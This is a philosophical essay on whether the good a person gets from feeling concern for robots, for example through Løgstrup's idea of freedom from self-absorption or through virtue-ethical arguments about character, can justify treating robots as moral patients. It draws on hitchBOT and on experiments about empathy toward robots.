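# Can benefits to the human agent justify moral concern for robots?

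## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Robot ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with how people should design, use and treat robots. One of its disputes is about sympathy. People feel sorry for robots, protect them and sometimes mourn them, and many of these people are quite sure that robots feel nothing. Some philosophers think this sympathy is confused. Others defend it, and one defence is that concern for a robot may benefit the person who feels it, perhaps enough to justify the concern.

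In 2015 many people mourned hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot 1.2 metres tall that Canadian researchers had built as a social experiment. It could recite facts and hold a limited conversation, as DW reported in *Hitchhiking robot wrecked in Philadelphia* (2015), and it relied on strangers to carry it. It had already travelled through Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. On its travels it went to a comic convention and a wedding and spent a week with a heavy metal band, according to Associated Press' *Hitchhiking robot's cross-country trip in US ends in Philly* (2015). It left Massachusetts for San Francisco on 17 July 2015, but two weeks later someone in Philadelphia took off its head and limbs and left it on a street in the Old City district, as CBS News recounted in *Life and times of the hitchhiking robot before brutal demise*.

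Some of hitchBOT's fans found its body, according to McMaster Daily News' *hitchBOT creators*. People who had never met the robot posted online under the tags #RIPHitchBot and #Vengebot. The theologian Simon Balle (2021) sees remarkable empathy in this outcry in *Empathic responses and moral status for social robots*. Frauke Zeller, one of hitchBOT's creators, told the Associated Press that she worried most about the children who had followed its travels, and the team withheld the robot's last photograph to spare them. The makers also contributed to the mood by announcing the end on their website in the robot's voice: "I guess sometimes bad things happen to good robots!" (quoted by DW).

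Some of that grief is easy to justify. The researchers lost their work, the followers lost a story they enjoyed, and whoever wrecked the robot spoiled a game that depended on the goodwill of strangers. Pity for hitchBOT itself is harder to explain. A robot that feels nothing and wants nothing cannot suffer when someone breaks it, so people who pitied it as they would pity a victim seem to be mistaken. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises the same difficulty in *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, about a video of a man kicking a Boston Dynamics robot dog. The video has had about 20 million views, and many commenters felt sorry for the machine or called the kick cruel. Sparrow agrees that it was cruel but finds the intuition puzzling, since the dog feels no pain.

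People have mourned other machines too. The University of Melbourne's *Abusing a robot won't hurt it* mentions a memorial that people in Washington made for Steve, a security robot that had "drowned" in a fountain, and the Buddhist funerals that Japanese owners held for their AIBO robot dogs after Sony withdrew technical support.

### Evidence that people respond to robots with empathy

Researchers had begun to study such reactions some years before hitchBOT's last trip. In *How anthropomorphism affects empathy toward robots*, Riek and colleagues (2009) studied how a robot's appearance affects people's empathy for it. (Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human.) Viewers watched 30-second clips of people shouting at robots or pushing them about. The robots ranged from a vacuum cleaner to an adult-sized android, and one clip showed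 a human for comparison. The viewers said how sorry they felt and which robot they would save in an earthquake. They felt more for the robots that looked more human. Balle gives the average for the android as 3.65 on a six-point scale, against 4.01 for the human. According to a fuller report of the experiment, which ran over the web with 120 participants, people's general ability to empathize did not predict how much empathy they expressed for the robots. That is a little surprising if the feeling is ordinary empathy directed at a new object.

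Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues compared a robot with a human in two experiments. In the first, 40 volunteers watched a small green robot that cried and choked when someone abused it and purred when someone was kind to it, as Scientific American described in *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*. In the second, *Investigations on empathy towards humans and robots using fMRI* (2014), 14 people watched videos of a human, a robot and an inanimate object being treated affectionately or violently, while a scanner tracked their brain activity through changes in blood flow. The scans showed no difference in the pattern of activity between the robot and the human in the affectionate scenes. They did show a difference in the violent scenes, where both the scans and the viewers' own reports suggested that viewers felt more distress for the human. With only 14 people, the experiment could easily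 have missed a modest difference in the affectionate scenes, so finding none is weak evidence that the responses were the same.

In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 students as they looked at 56 photographs of human or robot hands. Half the photographs showed a painful situation, such as a knife cutting a finger, and half showed a harmless one, such as the knife lying a short distance away. Between 500 and 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared, painful scenes produced a larger response than harmless ones for both human and robot hands. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds, the increase was significant only for human hands. However, the direct test of whether the two hands differed in this earlier window fell just short of significance (p = 0.079), so that contrast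 is tentative.

Balle cites the experiment as showing very similar levels of empathy for human and robot hands. The later brain response fits this, but when the students rated the pictures afterwards, the gap between painful and harmless scenes was wider for human hands. The robot hand also had the same basic shape as the human one, and Suzuki and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether a robot hand without fingers would have the same effect.

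More recent work has not made the brain evidence much firmer. Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, showed 39 students photographs of ten human and ten robot faces, with and without a needle piercing the skin or casing, and measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain. They found no difference between human and robot faces, but they also found none between needle and no needle, so the measurement may have missed the students' brain responses. The students' pain ratings were more informative. Human faces got higher ratings overall, but the needle raised the ratings by about the same amount for robots as for humans.

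The importance of human likeness is less settled than the early work suggested. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) assigned 201 people to watch one of three videos of robot abuse. Those who saw a many-legged "spider" lose its legs felt markedly less anger than those who saw a two-legged robot being kicked and shoved. In the videos of the two-legged robot, however, the people kicking it were also laughing, so the videos differed in cruelty as well as in the robot's shape. Schömbs, Klein and Roesler (2023), in *Feeling with a robot*, used no violence. Their 180 participants did an online task with a robot that looked either human-like or technical and had either a friendly description ("Charlie") or a technical one. Neither the looks nor the description significantly affected empathy, or whether people afterwards signed a petition or a guestbook for the robot.

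The remarks that Yang and colleagues collected are the most useful part of this work for the philosophical question, because they show people whose feelings conflict with their beliefs. One viewer of the spider video wrote, "It is morally acceptable, I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain." Another participant felt bad for a robot while noting that it had no feelings. Ignorance about machines does not explain reactions like these. Psychologists also treat the matter as open. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots* (2025), a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, starts from hitchBOT and discusses whether empathy for robots makes sense for humans at all.

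### The terms

A social robot is a physical machine built to interact with people through speech, gesture, movement or expression. This definition includes HitchBOT, which talked, but excludes chatbots without a body. Robot vacuum cleaners are a borderline case because nobody builds them for company, though Schömbs and colleagues cite owners who worried when their vacuum got stuck under a chair.

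Welfare is how well or badly a being's life goes for that being. A dent makes a car worth less to its owner, but it is not bad for the car, because nothing goes well or badly for a car. When we ask whether benefits to people could justify moral concern for robots, we assume that robots are like cars in this respect. Some philosophers would contest this assumption. John Danaher, whose view Balle discusses, argues that nobody can observe another being's inner states, and that a robot which behaves roughly like the beings that already count morally should count as well. Balle's own argument leaves open whether robots could come to have mental states or interests. The assumption lets us ask whether the good of human beings would be enough to justify the concern by itself. If robots did have welfare, that would be a further and more familiar reason to care about them.

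A moral patient is something that people can wrong, or whose treatment matters morally. A baby is a moral patient even though it isn't responsible for what it does. Usually both parts of the definition apply, but how people treat a war memorial may matter morally even though nobody can wrong the stone. Much of the disagreement about robots is over whether people can wrong them, as they can wrong a baby, or whether robots are more like the memorial.

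Moral concern is direct when it is based on the recipient's own interests and indirect when it is based on something else, such as effects on people. Someone who refuses to kick a dog because the kick would hurt it shows direct concern. Someone who refuses only because the dog's owner would be upset shows indirect concern, and would not object to the kick if the owner would never find out. If a robot has no welfare, it has no interests of its own to justify direct concern, so any justification has to be indirect.

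Empathy in the narrow sense means sharing or grasping what another feels. Sympathy is concern for another's good, whether or not one shares the feeling. A nurse can feel sorry for a frightened patient and remain calm. Researchers often use "empathy" for both. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots* groups sharing experiences with feeling compassion, and *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* adopts the psychologist Daniel Batson's definition of empathy as an "other-oriented emotion" that responds to the welfare of someone in need, which is closer to sympathy. Riek and colleagues were also, strictly speaking, asking about sympathy when they asked viewers how sorry they felt.

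The difference between empathy and sympathy matters for robots because a machine without feelings has none for empathy to share, and a machine without welfare has no good for sympathy to be concerned about. It is a separate dispute whether this makes either attitude unfitting, as fear is unfitting where there is no danger. Balle prefers the term "empathic response", meaning a spontaneous and unreflective concern for another's wellbeing, which is broad enough to cover most of what the experimenters measured.

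### Who benefits from a kind act

A kind act can benefit only its recipient, only the person who does it, or neither of them but a third party. Suppose a woman takes a pot of soup to her sick neighbour. If he eats it and recovers sooner, while she gets nothing but a late night and nobody else hears of it, only he benefits. If he pours it down the sink, but she goes home in better spirits because she stopped brooding over her own troubles for an hour, only she benefits. If he pours it away and she is merely tired, but a boy who saw her with the pot is prompted to visit his grandmother the next day, the grandmother benefits, though neither the woman nor her neighbour does.

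Balle uses "first-person" benefit for the good that a moral response does to the person who responds, here the woman, and "third-person" benefit for the good it does to the recipient, the neighbour with the soup. The second term is easy to misread as the good of some third party, such as the grandmother. "Benefit to the recipient" is plainer, and it leaves "benefit to other people" for those who are neither the responder nor the recipient.

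If a robot takes the neighbour's place, and we assume it has no welfare, the benefit to the recipient disappears, but the benefits to the woman and to other people remain. Balle's argument that empathy frees people from self-absorption concerns the woman's own good. Popular warnings about cruelty to robots tend not to distinguish the agent's good from other people's. The headline of the University of Melbourne article, for instance, warns that abusing a robot could make someone a crueller person. That would harm the people and animals the abuser meets next. The claim that it would also harm the abuser needs a separate argument, since some cruel people seem to live well.

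### What a justification might deliver

Even a clear benefit leaves open how much it justifies. Take a man who keeps his broken companion robot on a shelf, talks to it now and then, and will not let his nephews smash it for fun. A defence of his behaviour might aim at any of four conclusions:

- His concern is permissible: he does nothing wrong in having it or acting on it.
- There is some reason for his concern, which other reasons may outweigh.
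- He has a duty to show it, so that he would act wrongly if he handed the nephews a hammer.
- The robot has moral status: it counts morally in its own right, and the nephews would wrong the robot itself by smashing it.

Permission needs little justification. People may keep and fuss over old cars without showing that it does them good. A benefit becomes relevant to permission mainly when someone has raised an objection, for example that the man is deceiving himself or neglecting his friends. A benefit to the man most naturally supports the second conclusion. If his habit makes him less lonely, that counts in its favour, though a sick friend's need for the same hours may count for more.

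A duty is harder to derive from a first-person benefit. An evening walk would do most people good, but few would say that they act wrongly by staying in. To establish a duty, the argument needs something more, such as a duty to oneself or an effect on others. Even then, the duty would not show that the robot has moral status. If the robot belonged to a neighbour, the nephews would have a duty to leave it alone, but they would owe that duty to the neighbour.

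Balle claims only that taking a robot as a moral patient is "permissible rather than obligatory", and only for particular people in relation to particular robots. The claim is still ambitious, because it permits treating the robot as a moral patient, and Balle presents it as a defence of patienthood for robots. But permission to treat a robot as a moral patient does not make it one, just as a child may treat a doll as a baby without the doll being one.

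## The argument from Løgstrup that empathy frees people from self-absorption

If pity for robots is justified by the good it does the person who feels it, its defenders should be able to say what that good is. Balle finds an answer in the work of Knud Ejler Løgstrup (1905–1981), a Danish theologian and philosopher who is famous in Denmark but little known in the English-speaking world. Balle is drawn to Løgstrup's high opinion of unreflective kindness. Løgstrup thought that a person who helps without thinking does better than someone who first has to work out what is right. Kantians and utilitarians tend to look for morality in deliberation and have little to say in favour of helping without thinking.

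### Holding something of another person's life

Løgstrup's ethics starts from people's dependence on one another. In *The Ethical Demand* (1956), he argues that we never deal with another person without holding something of that person's life in our hands. It may be very little, such as a good mood that a bored look can spoil and a friendly word can restore, or a great deal, as when a parent's behaviour marks a child for life. Rabjerg (2017), in *Løgstrup's Ontological Ethics*, notes that commentators have mostly written about the threatening side of this power, although the same dependence also lets people make one another's lives go well.

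This power creates a demand that whoever holds something of another's life should take care of it. Løgstrup called his view "ontological" ethics because the duty comes from the way human lives depend on one another. He contrasted it with theories that base duty on a command, which he attributed to Kant and Kierkegaard, and with theories that base it on what people happen to want.

The demand is silent, meaning that it contains no rules. It requires people to look after the other person but leaves them to find out how, and in a particular case even whether to lie or steal may be an open question. It is also one-sided, in that those who care for someone may not ask for anything in return. Løgstrup connects this with the idea that everyone has received life as an unearned gift. In *Beyond the Ethical Demand (Book 1); and, Concern for the Other*, a reviewer of his later writings wonders how God's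 gift could oblige anyone unless people already had a duty of gratitude, or God had authority on some other basis.

Løgstrup admits that nobody can fulfil the demand. It is a demand to love others, including enemies, when most people could manage good behaviour at best. Someone who has to be aware of the demand before helping has already failed to meet it, because a loving person would have helped already. Rabjerg illustrates this with the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two men walk past an injured traveller before the Samaritan stops. If one of them had helped out of duty, the traveller would have been bandaged, but the man should have acted from mercy. Løgstrup describes morality as a supply of "substitutive motives for substitutive acts", which people need because they so often fail to love.

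### The two accounts

Løgstrup thinks love fails because of incurvature, the self's tendency to be absorbed in itself, an idea he takes from Martin Luther. *Freedom from the Self* (Rabjerg and Stern, 2018) quotes a sermon in which Løgstrup compares the self to a house with closed curtains and mirrored walls, where we walk from the room of pride to the sitting room of convenience and then the chamber of resentment. Trying to become less selfish makes things worse, because it is another way of thinking about oneself. Luther had discovered this as a monk, when penance and prayer kept his mind fixed on his own salvation.

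Luther concluded that only God's grace could free him. According to Rabjerg and Stern, Løgstrup gives a secular version of this idea, in which other people free us. He had already written in a notebook from the late 1930s that human beings are their own prisoners and that only their fellow human beings can release them. When another person's need becomes clear to us, we have to deal with it, and for as long as that takes we stop being absorbed in ourselves.

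But if people are as selfish as this, their acts of kindness need explaining. Løgstrup does so by describing two accounts, like those in a bank. Distrust, hatred and jealousy go on the ego's account, and each person must answer for them. Trust and love go on the account of life itself, which gives them to people before they have done anything to deserve them. Løgstrup did not allow anything to be moved from one account to the other. He even rejected the remark that there is "at least some good" in a person, because it credits the ego with something it only received. Rabjerg reports that Løgstrup conceded that all this is an interpretation of human life and that nobody can prove it.

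In later texts, some of them translated in Løgstrup and van Kooten Niekerk's *Beyond the Ethical Demand*, Løgstrup called the good things he credited to life the sovereign expressions of life. His examples include trust, mercy, love and openness of speech. They are sovereign because they overpower self-absorption without an act of will. One person's distress evokes another's mercy, much as a person's mere presence evokes trust, so nobody can produce these expressions by trying. *Windows of (Dis) Trust*, a psychological paper that draws on Løgstrup, says that people can protect trust but can neither master nor cultivate it. For the same reason, Løgstrup was suspicious of attempts to cultivate one's own virtue.

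On Rabjerg's account, a sovereign expression serves no goal except the other person's wellbeing. It is still good for the person in whom it appears. Løgstrup thought that people are most themselves at such moments and cannot become so by reflecting on who they are. Balle refers here to Kees van Kooten Niekerk, the Løgstrup scholar who edited the translated texts and has analysed this "realization of self".

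How another person's need reaches someone who is self-absorbed is harder to explain. Rabjerg and Stern treat this as a serious problem for Løgstrup, since Luther could at least appeal to grace. They reject several explanations and conclude that it simply happens, and that a theory of how it happens would distort the experience. They compare it with a passage by the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who describes brooding at a window over some injury to her prestige when she notices a hovering kestrel. For a moment she is aware of nothing but the kestrel, and when she returns to the injury it matters less. Løgstrup came to think that nature and art could draw people's attention away from themselves in a similar way.

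### The argument in steps

In Balle's terms, sovereign expressions perform a "double task", because they bring both first-person and third-person benefits. Løgstrup probably thought of the responder's benefit as a by-product, as Balle concedes, but if the two benefits are distinct then one might occur without the other. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. People respond to social robots with spontaneous concern.
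2. Such a response can be a sovereign expression of life, or the beginning of one.
3. Sovereign expressions benefit the responder as well as the recipient, because they break the responder's self-absorption.
4. The responder's benefit does not depend on whether the recipient has interests.
5. So a spontaneous response to a robot can benefit the responder, even if the robot has no interests.
6. A benefit of this kind can make it acceptable to treat the robot as a moral patient.
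7. So it can be acceptable for a person to treat a robot as a moral patient.

Balle does not state the sixth step separately, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The fourth step allows Balle to leave open whether robots could ever have minds.

The experiments on empathy for robots support only the first step. Someone who watches a video of a man kicking a robot may feel an impulse to help but cannot act on it, and Balle grants that such an impulse is far from a complete sovereign expression. Many existing robots may also be too limited for anyone to carry the response through, in which case Balle expects people to feel awkward. Unlike viewers in a laboratory, the drivers who gave hitchBOT a lift did act to help a robot.

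The researchers also did not measure the effect that the third and fourth steps depend on. They asked people how sorry or angry they felt and recorded their brain activity, but they did not ask whether people were less preoccupied with themselves afterwards. Rabjerg and Stern give no mechanism for this effect, so we cannot predict from Løgstrup's theory that a damaged robot will affect people as an injured traveller does, and would have to test whether it does.

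### The tourists who came to dinner

Balle makes the case with a story about a friend who came across two tourists lost in her small town, looking for something to eat after all the shops and restaurants had closed. She was so overcome with empathy that she invited them home before she could think it over. She did not ask herself whether her family would mind, whether she could spare the money, or why the couple's bad planning should be her problem. She cooked for them, and an openness and kindness grew at the table that was "not just hers, nor solely theirs". She has often called that night one of her best memories, and she felt more open towards the world for some time afterwards.

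Balle then imagines that the couple were actors who only pretended to be lost. The friend would not really have helped them, but she might still have escaped from her own selfishness for an evening. The same holds if they were philosophical zombies, imaginary beings who behave exactly like people but experience nothing. If this holds for zombies, Balle sees no reason in principle why it should not hold for a robot, though the robot would have to be much more sophisticated than today's. He thinks something similar could already happen, on a smaller scale, with existing robots.

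The example of the actors is weaker than it seems, because although they didn't need a meal, they were people and may have enjoyed the food and the company. The friend still held a little of their lives in her hands, in the sense Løgstrup meant when he wrote of a passing mood. The recipient's benefit disappears altogether only in the zombie example. Balle seems to be right about the evening itself in that case, since the friend could not have told the difference and the dinner would have had the same effect on her state of mind that night if her guests had been people.

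The robot differs from the actors and zombies because the friend would know what it was, unless someone had disguised it very well. She is mistaken about the actors or zombies, and her actions make sense given that mistake. If she knows that her guest is a machine that does not eat, it is unclear why she would invite it home. Balle replies that this knowledge need not prevent empathy, because people can "imaginatively perceive" a robot as having feelings while knowing that it has none. Some viewers told Yang and colleagues that they felt hurt or bad for a robot against their own judgement, which supports Balle's claim that people can respond this way. But it is not evidence that they benefit, since feeling hurt because a mechanical spider has lost its legs is very different from having one of the best nights of one's life.

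Suppose the friend learns a month later that the tourists were actors in a hidden-camera programme. She might laugh and be glad that she had asked them in. Or she might feel like a fool, and the memory would be spoiled, because part of what she had treasured was having helped two people who were open with her in return. If the second reaction is common, the responder's benefit depends more on the recipient's than the fourth step allows.

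A later article by Balle and Nissen, *Responsive Bodies* (2023), makes the robot dinner look even more one-sided. Balle and Nissen argue that people understand one another largely through their bodies, as when we recognise the shame in a blush without reasoning about it. On their view, the relationships people live by depend on a bodily reality that robots do not share, because robots have no feelings and no basic interests in the world. The article does not return to the argument from Løgstrup. But if Balle and Nissen are right, it is doubtful that anything could develop between the friend and a robot as it did between her and the tourists, and any effect would be on her alone.

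### Why the claim is weak, and what happens when feelings change

Balle calls the resulting patienthood "weak" because it only permits particular people to treat particular robots as moral patients. A "strong" view would require every moral agent to do so. Balle avoids the strong view because people respond to robots differently, and a status that rests on some people's responses can't bind those who don't share them. He suspects that the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who base robots' moral standing on relations and draw on Emmanuel Levinas, lean towards a stronger conclusion than such premises can support.

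In a hypothetical care home, a robot stands in the common room. One resident, Inger, says good night to it every evening and asks the staff not to leave it in the dark. Another, Poul, hangs his coat on it. On Balle's view, Inger may treat the robot as a moral patient, and Poul does nothing wrong by using it as a coat stand. These claims are consistent as long as they mean only that Inger has a permission and Poul has no matching duty. If Poul knocked the robot over to spite Inger, he would wrong her and not the robot.

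Suppose Inger gets bored with the robot after a year. Balle raises this kind of case and asks whether a robot would then be a moral patient "only sometimes", but he leaves open how unstable the status is. On his premises, it seems to lapse. The robot loses nothing by this, and neither does Inger if she has found something better to do. But moral status usually matters most when sympathy runs out. A child whose parents have tired of her still counts as much as before, which is why other people can hold the parents to their duties. If the robot's status ends when Inger's sympathy does, nobody can appeal to that status to object to how she then treats it.

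Balle could answer, correctly, that a robot without welfare needs no protection. But then the word "patienthood" seems to add nothing to the statement that Inger may go on saying good night. In Løgstrup's ethics, the demand remains even when a person doesn't feel moved to help. If the Samaritan had felt no mercy, he would still have had to act as if he had. It would be odd to say that Inger must act as if she cared about the robot on an evening when she cannot be bothered with it.

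*The Reflections of Robots*, Balle's summary of his doctoral dissertation, later put the conclusion more cautiously, saying that treating robots "as if they were moral patients" may benefit people. This is easier to defend than the claim that it is acceptable to regard robots as moral patients. *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* (2022), by a researcher at Balle's university in Aarhus, concludes instead that anything people engage with through empathy or sympathy is due at least "minimal" moral consideration, which is a stronger claim than that such consideration is permissible.

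### Whether Løgstrup's ethics can carry the argument

No one seems to have published a detailed reply to Balle. The most pressing objections come from Løgstrup's own ideas, and Balle mentions some of them in footnotes.

Balle writes that the ethical demand "impinges on" people who watch someone torture a robot. This is puzzling, because the demand is to take care of the part of another's life that one holds in one's hands, and if a robot has no welfare, no one holds any part of its life. If the demand did apply, concern for the robot would be a duty, but Balle claims only that it is permissible. The argument would be better if it dropped the demand and kept the sovereign expressions of life. Rabjerg's reading partly allows this, since he traces the demand to people's power to harm one another and the sovereign expressions to their power to do one another good. However, both powers belong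 to people whose lives are entangled, and Rabjerg says that a sovereign expression has its immediate origin in the other person.

Løgstrup later looked beyond human relationships. In *K.E. Løgstrup on Person and Ecology*, Nilsson finds a deep connection in Løgstrup's thought between ethics among people and the natural world. This connection hardly extends to robots, because Løgstrup regarded human beings as part of nature and they could not live without it, while most people live well without a social robot.

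A defender of Balle might reply that a life only has to appear to be at stake. Løgstrup says that compassion awakens when we perceive that something is hampering another person's life, and perceptions can be wrong. A man who jumps into a canal to save what turns out to be a shop dummy has surely shown mercy, but he would not jump in again once he knew it was a dummy. The example therefore supports Balle's argument only for people who mistake a robot for a living being, and most of the people Balle wants to defend have not made that mistake.

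Balle admits in a footnote that sovereign expressions may come only as "complete packages", so that half an expression would amount to nothing. If this means that the recipient has to end up better off, it is too strict. The sick neighbour in the earlier example poured the soup down the sink and got no benefit from it, yet the woman's kindness was complete. More plausibly, it means that there has to be someone whose good is at stake. The woman with the soup meets this condition, but the owner of a robot does not, because a robot has no wellbeing to aim at. This second reading fits Løgstrup better, because he thinks a sovereign expression aims only at the other's wellbeing, which it can do even if it fails to improve it.

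On this reading, concern for a robot resembles mercy but is not an instance of it, so the second step of the argument fails. Balle could still say that such concern does people as much good as mercy does. That may be true, but Løgstrup's ethics would no longer support the claim, which would need separate evidence.

Another footnote contains perhaps the most damaging objection. Critics of sex robots say that a partner built to go along with every wish offers little more than self-gratification. Balle wonders whether very agreeable social robots in general might add to their users' self-absorption instead of relieving it. If nobody is there and users are responding to an echo of themselves, their feelings are the self-encircling kind that Løgstrup contrasted with the sovereign expressions of life.

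Løgstrup's account of how people free one another strengthens the objection. He observed that when we are away from people we dislike, we form pictures of them, which usually collapse when we meet them again because their presence leaves no room for the pictures. Other people can free us from self-absorption because there is more to them than we have imagined. Much of what users find in a robot, however, is what they have projected onto it. Balle himself quotes a remark by Airenti, who studies anthropomorphism, that people keep for themselves "the power to fill their mind". Rabjerg and Stern add that, for Løgstrup, people turn inward partly because their dependence on others threatens their control over their own lives. Users need not feel this threat from a robot they can switch off. Wales (2020) expects social robots to have this problem by design, because they will be consumer products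 that companies make to obey and satisfy their users.

Still, the objection applies to some robots more than others. HitchBOT was not obedient, or at least not very useful, and anyone who took it along had to carry it and put up with its conversation. A robot that gets stuck and needs help at a bad moment may draw its owner's attention outward more than one that flatters him. Balle also mentions the possibility that people who respond to a robot are really in contact with the minds of its designers, as a reader can feel in contact with a novelist. They would then be responding to real people, but the proper object of their concern would be the designers, who might well have a commercial motive.

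Murdoch's kestrel might support Balle's argument better than the tourists do. Murdoch stops brooding when she sees the kestrel, though she does nothing for it and it needs nothing from her. If Løgstrup is right that art can have a similar effect, then even something with no welfare, such as a painting, can turn people outward. Perhaps a robot can too, even one that nobody could help. This is good support for the idea that the responder's benefit does not depend on the recipient's interests.

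Murdoch's example of the kestrel supports the idea that attention to something else can free people from self-absorption, but it does not depend on empathy. She did not have to pity the bird. Similarly, nobody thinks that a painting is a moral patient because looking at it makes people forget their troubles. If a robot works in the same way, its owner has a reason to pay attention to it, but not a reason to treat it as something he could wrong. To justify that, Balle would have to show that empathy for a robot frees people from self-absorption in a way that merely watching it does not.

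## The virtue-ethical argument from the agent's character

Løgstrup was suspicious of people who work on their own goodness, because the work keeps them thinking about themselves. Virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle, recommends such work. It asks what sort of person one should be, and it judges actions by the character they come from and the character they help to form. A virtue, such as kindness, is a settled tendency to feel, think and act well, and a vice is a settled tendency to do these things badly. Aristotle thought the virtues make up a large part of a good human life, so that a cruel man, even if he is rich and pleased with himself, lives worse than a kind one.

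The argument connects character with first-person benefit through the idea that a good character is part of a good life. If so, whatever keeps a person's character good benefits that person, whether or not they notice. Someone who believes that cruel people can live well will reject this step, and others object that the argument makes morality self-centred. Philosophers of robotics like it because they can assess the person without a theory of what goes on inside the robot.

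### Showing a vice and acquiring one

Suppose a man beats his robot dog every evening. A virtue ethicist can object that the beatings show that he is cruel. This expressive claim would be true of tonight's beating even if he died that night without meeting another living creature. A virtue ethicist can also object that the beatings are making him cruel, or crueller than he was. This formative claim would be false if a year of beatings left his character unchanged. In *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, Miyahara and Shimizu draw the same distinction between the "moral character" and "moral cultivation" arguments, and point out that only the cultivation argument depends on facts about how people change.

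Sparrow (2020) relies on the expressive claim in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* and supports it with three imagined cases. In one, a man flies into a rage at a lifelike robot dog that cowers and cries, and "kills" it with a baseball bat. In another, the owner of two robot butlers is courteous to the white one but swears at the black one and beats it. In the third, someone builds a robot in the likeness of a former partner and sexually assaults it. Sparrow expects most people to find something wrong in all three cases, although the robots feel nothing and belong to the people who mistreat them.

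Sparrow argues that vices consist partly of characteristic feelings and fantasies. He thinks only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, so the enjoyment is enough to show cruelty, whatever the person does afterwards. He also has a tactical reason for not relying on effects on later behaviour. People have disagreed for decades about whether violent games and pornography change behaviour, and he thinks an argument that depends on the answer will persuade only those who already accept that answer.

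Ordinary observers distinguish less carefully between the present and the future. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a study of how people react to robot abuse, participants who watched someone mistreat a two-legged robot often talked about the abuser's character. One thought that a person who wants to treat a robot badly probably wants to do the same to people. Another called it a moral failing to bully something that cannot fight back. The first remark is a prediction that evidence could refute. The second is closer to Sparrow's view, although it is odd to fault someone for bullying a thing that has nothing to defend. Yang and colleagues found that people they scored as less morally progressive tended to judge by character, while those they scored as more progressive tended to reason about future consequences. The expressive claim may therefore seem obvious to some people and irrelevant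 to others.

Sparrow's explanation fits poorly with the case that started much of this discussion, a Boston Dynamics video in which a man kicks a robot dog to show that it can keep its balance. If he takes no pleasure in the kick, it is hard to see what vice it expresses. Viewers who call the kick cruel may be reacting to how it looks.

### Why a robot differs from a toaster

Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald give the most detailed virtue-ethical defence of concern for robots in *Sympathy for Dolores* (2019), named after a robot heroine in the television series *Westworld*. They begin by rejecting robot rights. Some defenders of robot rights appeal to properties such as sentience or free will, but existing robots lack these, and nobody knows how to tell when a robot would have them. Others say that rights are social conventions, which societies have already extended to companies and parts of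 nature and could also extend to robots that take part in social life. They find this second argument more promising, but they think it supports only some consideration for robots, well short of rights. They borrow Sparrow's test of whether people would ever put the preservation of a robot above the rights of a human being. People would not, and they go on buying robots as tools.

The remaining consideration is the user's character. Cappuccio and colleagues argue that mistreating a robot "reveals" a defect in the abuser and then reinforces it, in him and in anyone who copies him. They therefore make both the expressive and the formative claim. They call giving in to one's bad inclinations with a robot a form of self-harm, meaning that it keeps the abuser from becoming as good as he could be, not that it damages his health or prospects. They also say that robots should count as moral patients,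 but the obligations they have in mind are not necessarily owed to the robot. This is indirect concern, so the word "patient" overstates what their argument supports, as it does in Balle's case.

Coeckelbergh objected that earlier versions of the argument had no clear stopping point. If swearing at a robot is bad for a person's character, swearing at a toaster or a slow computer might be too. Cappuccio and colleagues answer with social recognition theory, which holds that people get their sense of who they are partly from how others acknowledge them. A man comes to see himself as a father, for example, partly because his child and neighbours treat him as one. A toaster gives its user no such acknowledgement, but a social robot simulates it by turning towards him, answering and obeying. He responds with the habits he has learned among people, and those responses are real and shape him even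 though the relationship is simulated and he need not believe that the robot is a person.

They also use the theory to explain how the damage might happen. People who give orders to others usually need some competence to get that role, and they have to answer to somebody. The owner of a social robot only has to pay for it. The robot then treats him as its master, never questions him and overlooks his bad manners. Cappuccio and colleagues expect many owners to enjoy this and develop a sense of entitlement. They think that, in the worst case, owners might come to excuse the abuse of living creatures or even commit it themselves. They admit that the evidence for this is sparse.

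This answer makes a robot's moral importance depend on how each user sees it. Cappuccio and colleagues accept that abusing robots would not breed vice if people did not anthropomorphize them. Poul, who hangs his coat on the care-home robot, does not anthropomorphize it, so he does not risk becoming vicious. If his attitude is harmless, the safest policy might be for everyone to adopt it.

Cappuccio and colleagues consider whether people should train themselves not to see minds in robots, and reject the idea for most cases. They argue that people rely on the tendency to see minds in things to understand one another, so someone who suppressed it with robots could dull his empathy in general. They give no evidence for this, and it is not obviously true. A puppeteer who drops her puppets into a box after the show does not seem to become colder to her friends. Their own examples also limit the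 argument. They excuse a worker whose job is to dismantle old robots, or to test new ones by kicking them hard as they walk, because he has never had a social relationship with them. The same standard would excuse the man in the Boston Dynamics video. They ask for more caution with a child whose parents can no longer afford to maintain her robot dog. The parents might spare her the worst of the separation or hold a funeral, and she might even learn something about loss. This example supports taking care with an attachment that already exists, but gives no reason to form one.

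### The paradox of the robot servant

Cappuccio and colleagues end with a problem they cannot solve, which they call the "anthropomorphizing while dehumanizing" paradox. Manufacturers build social robots to look and behave like people, so that users will respond to them as people, but sell them as property to command and throw away. The buyer therefore has to see the robot as a person while using it as an object. Cappuccio and colleagues compare the buyer's position to a slave owner's, and suspect that a robot may corrupt its owner even more than a human slave would. A slave's presence might trouble the master's conscience, whereas the robot's owner knows there is nobody to answer to and can enjoy the power undisturbed.

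They see two ways out, but both have drawbacks. Designers could make robots less lifelike, but then a frightened child or a disabled patient might not trust them. Or users could learn to care for their robots and respect them, but this would strengthen their attachment to things they still own and will one day have to scrap, which could make the contradiction worse. The second problem is awkward for the whole argument, because if kindness can make the contradiction worse, being kind to a robot is not reliably good for the owner's character.

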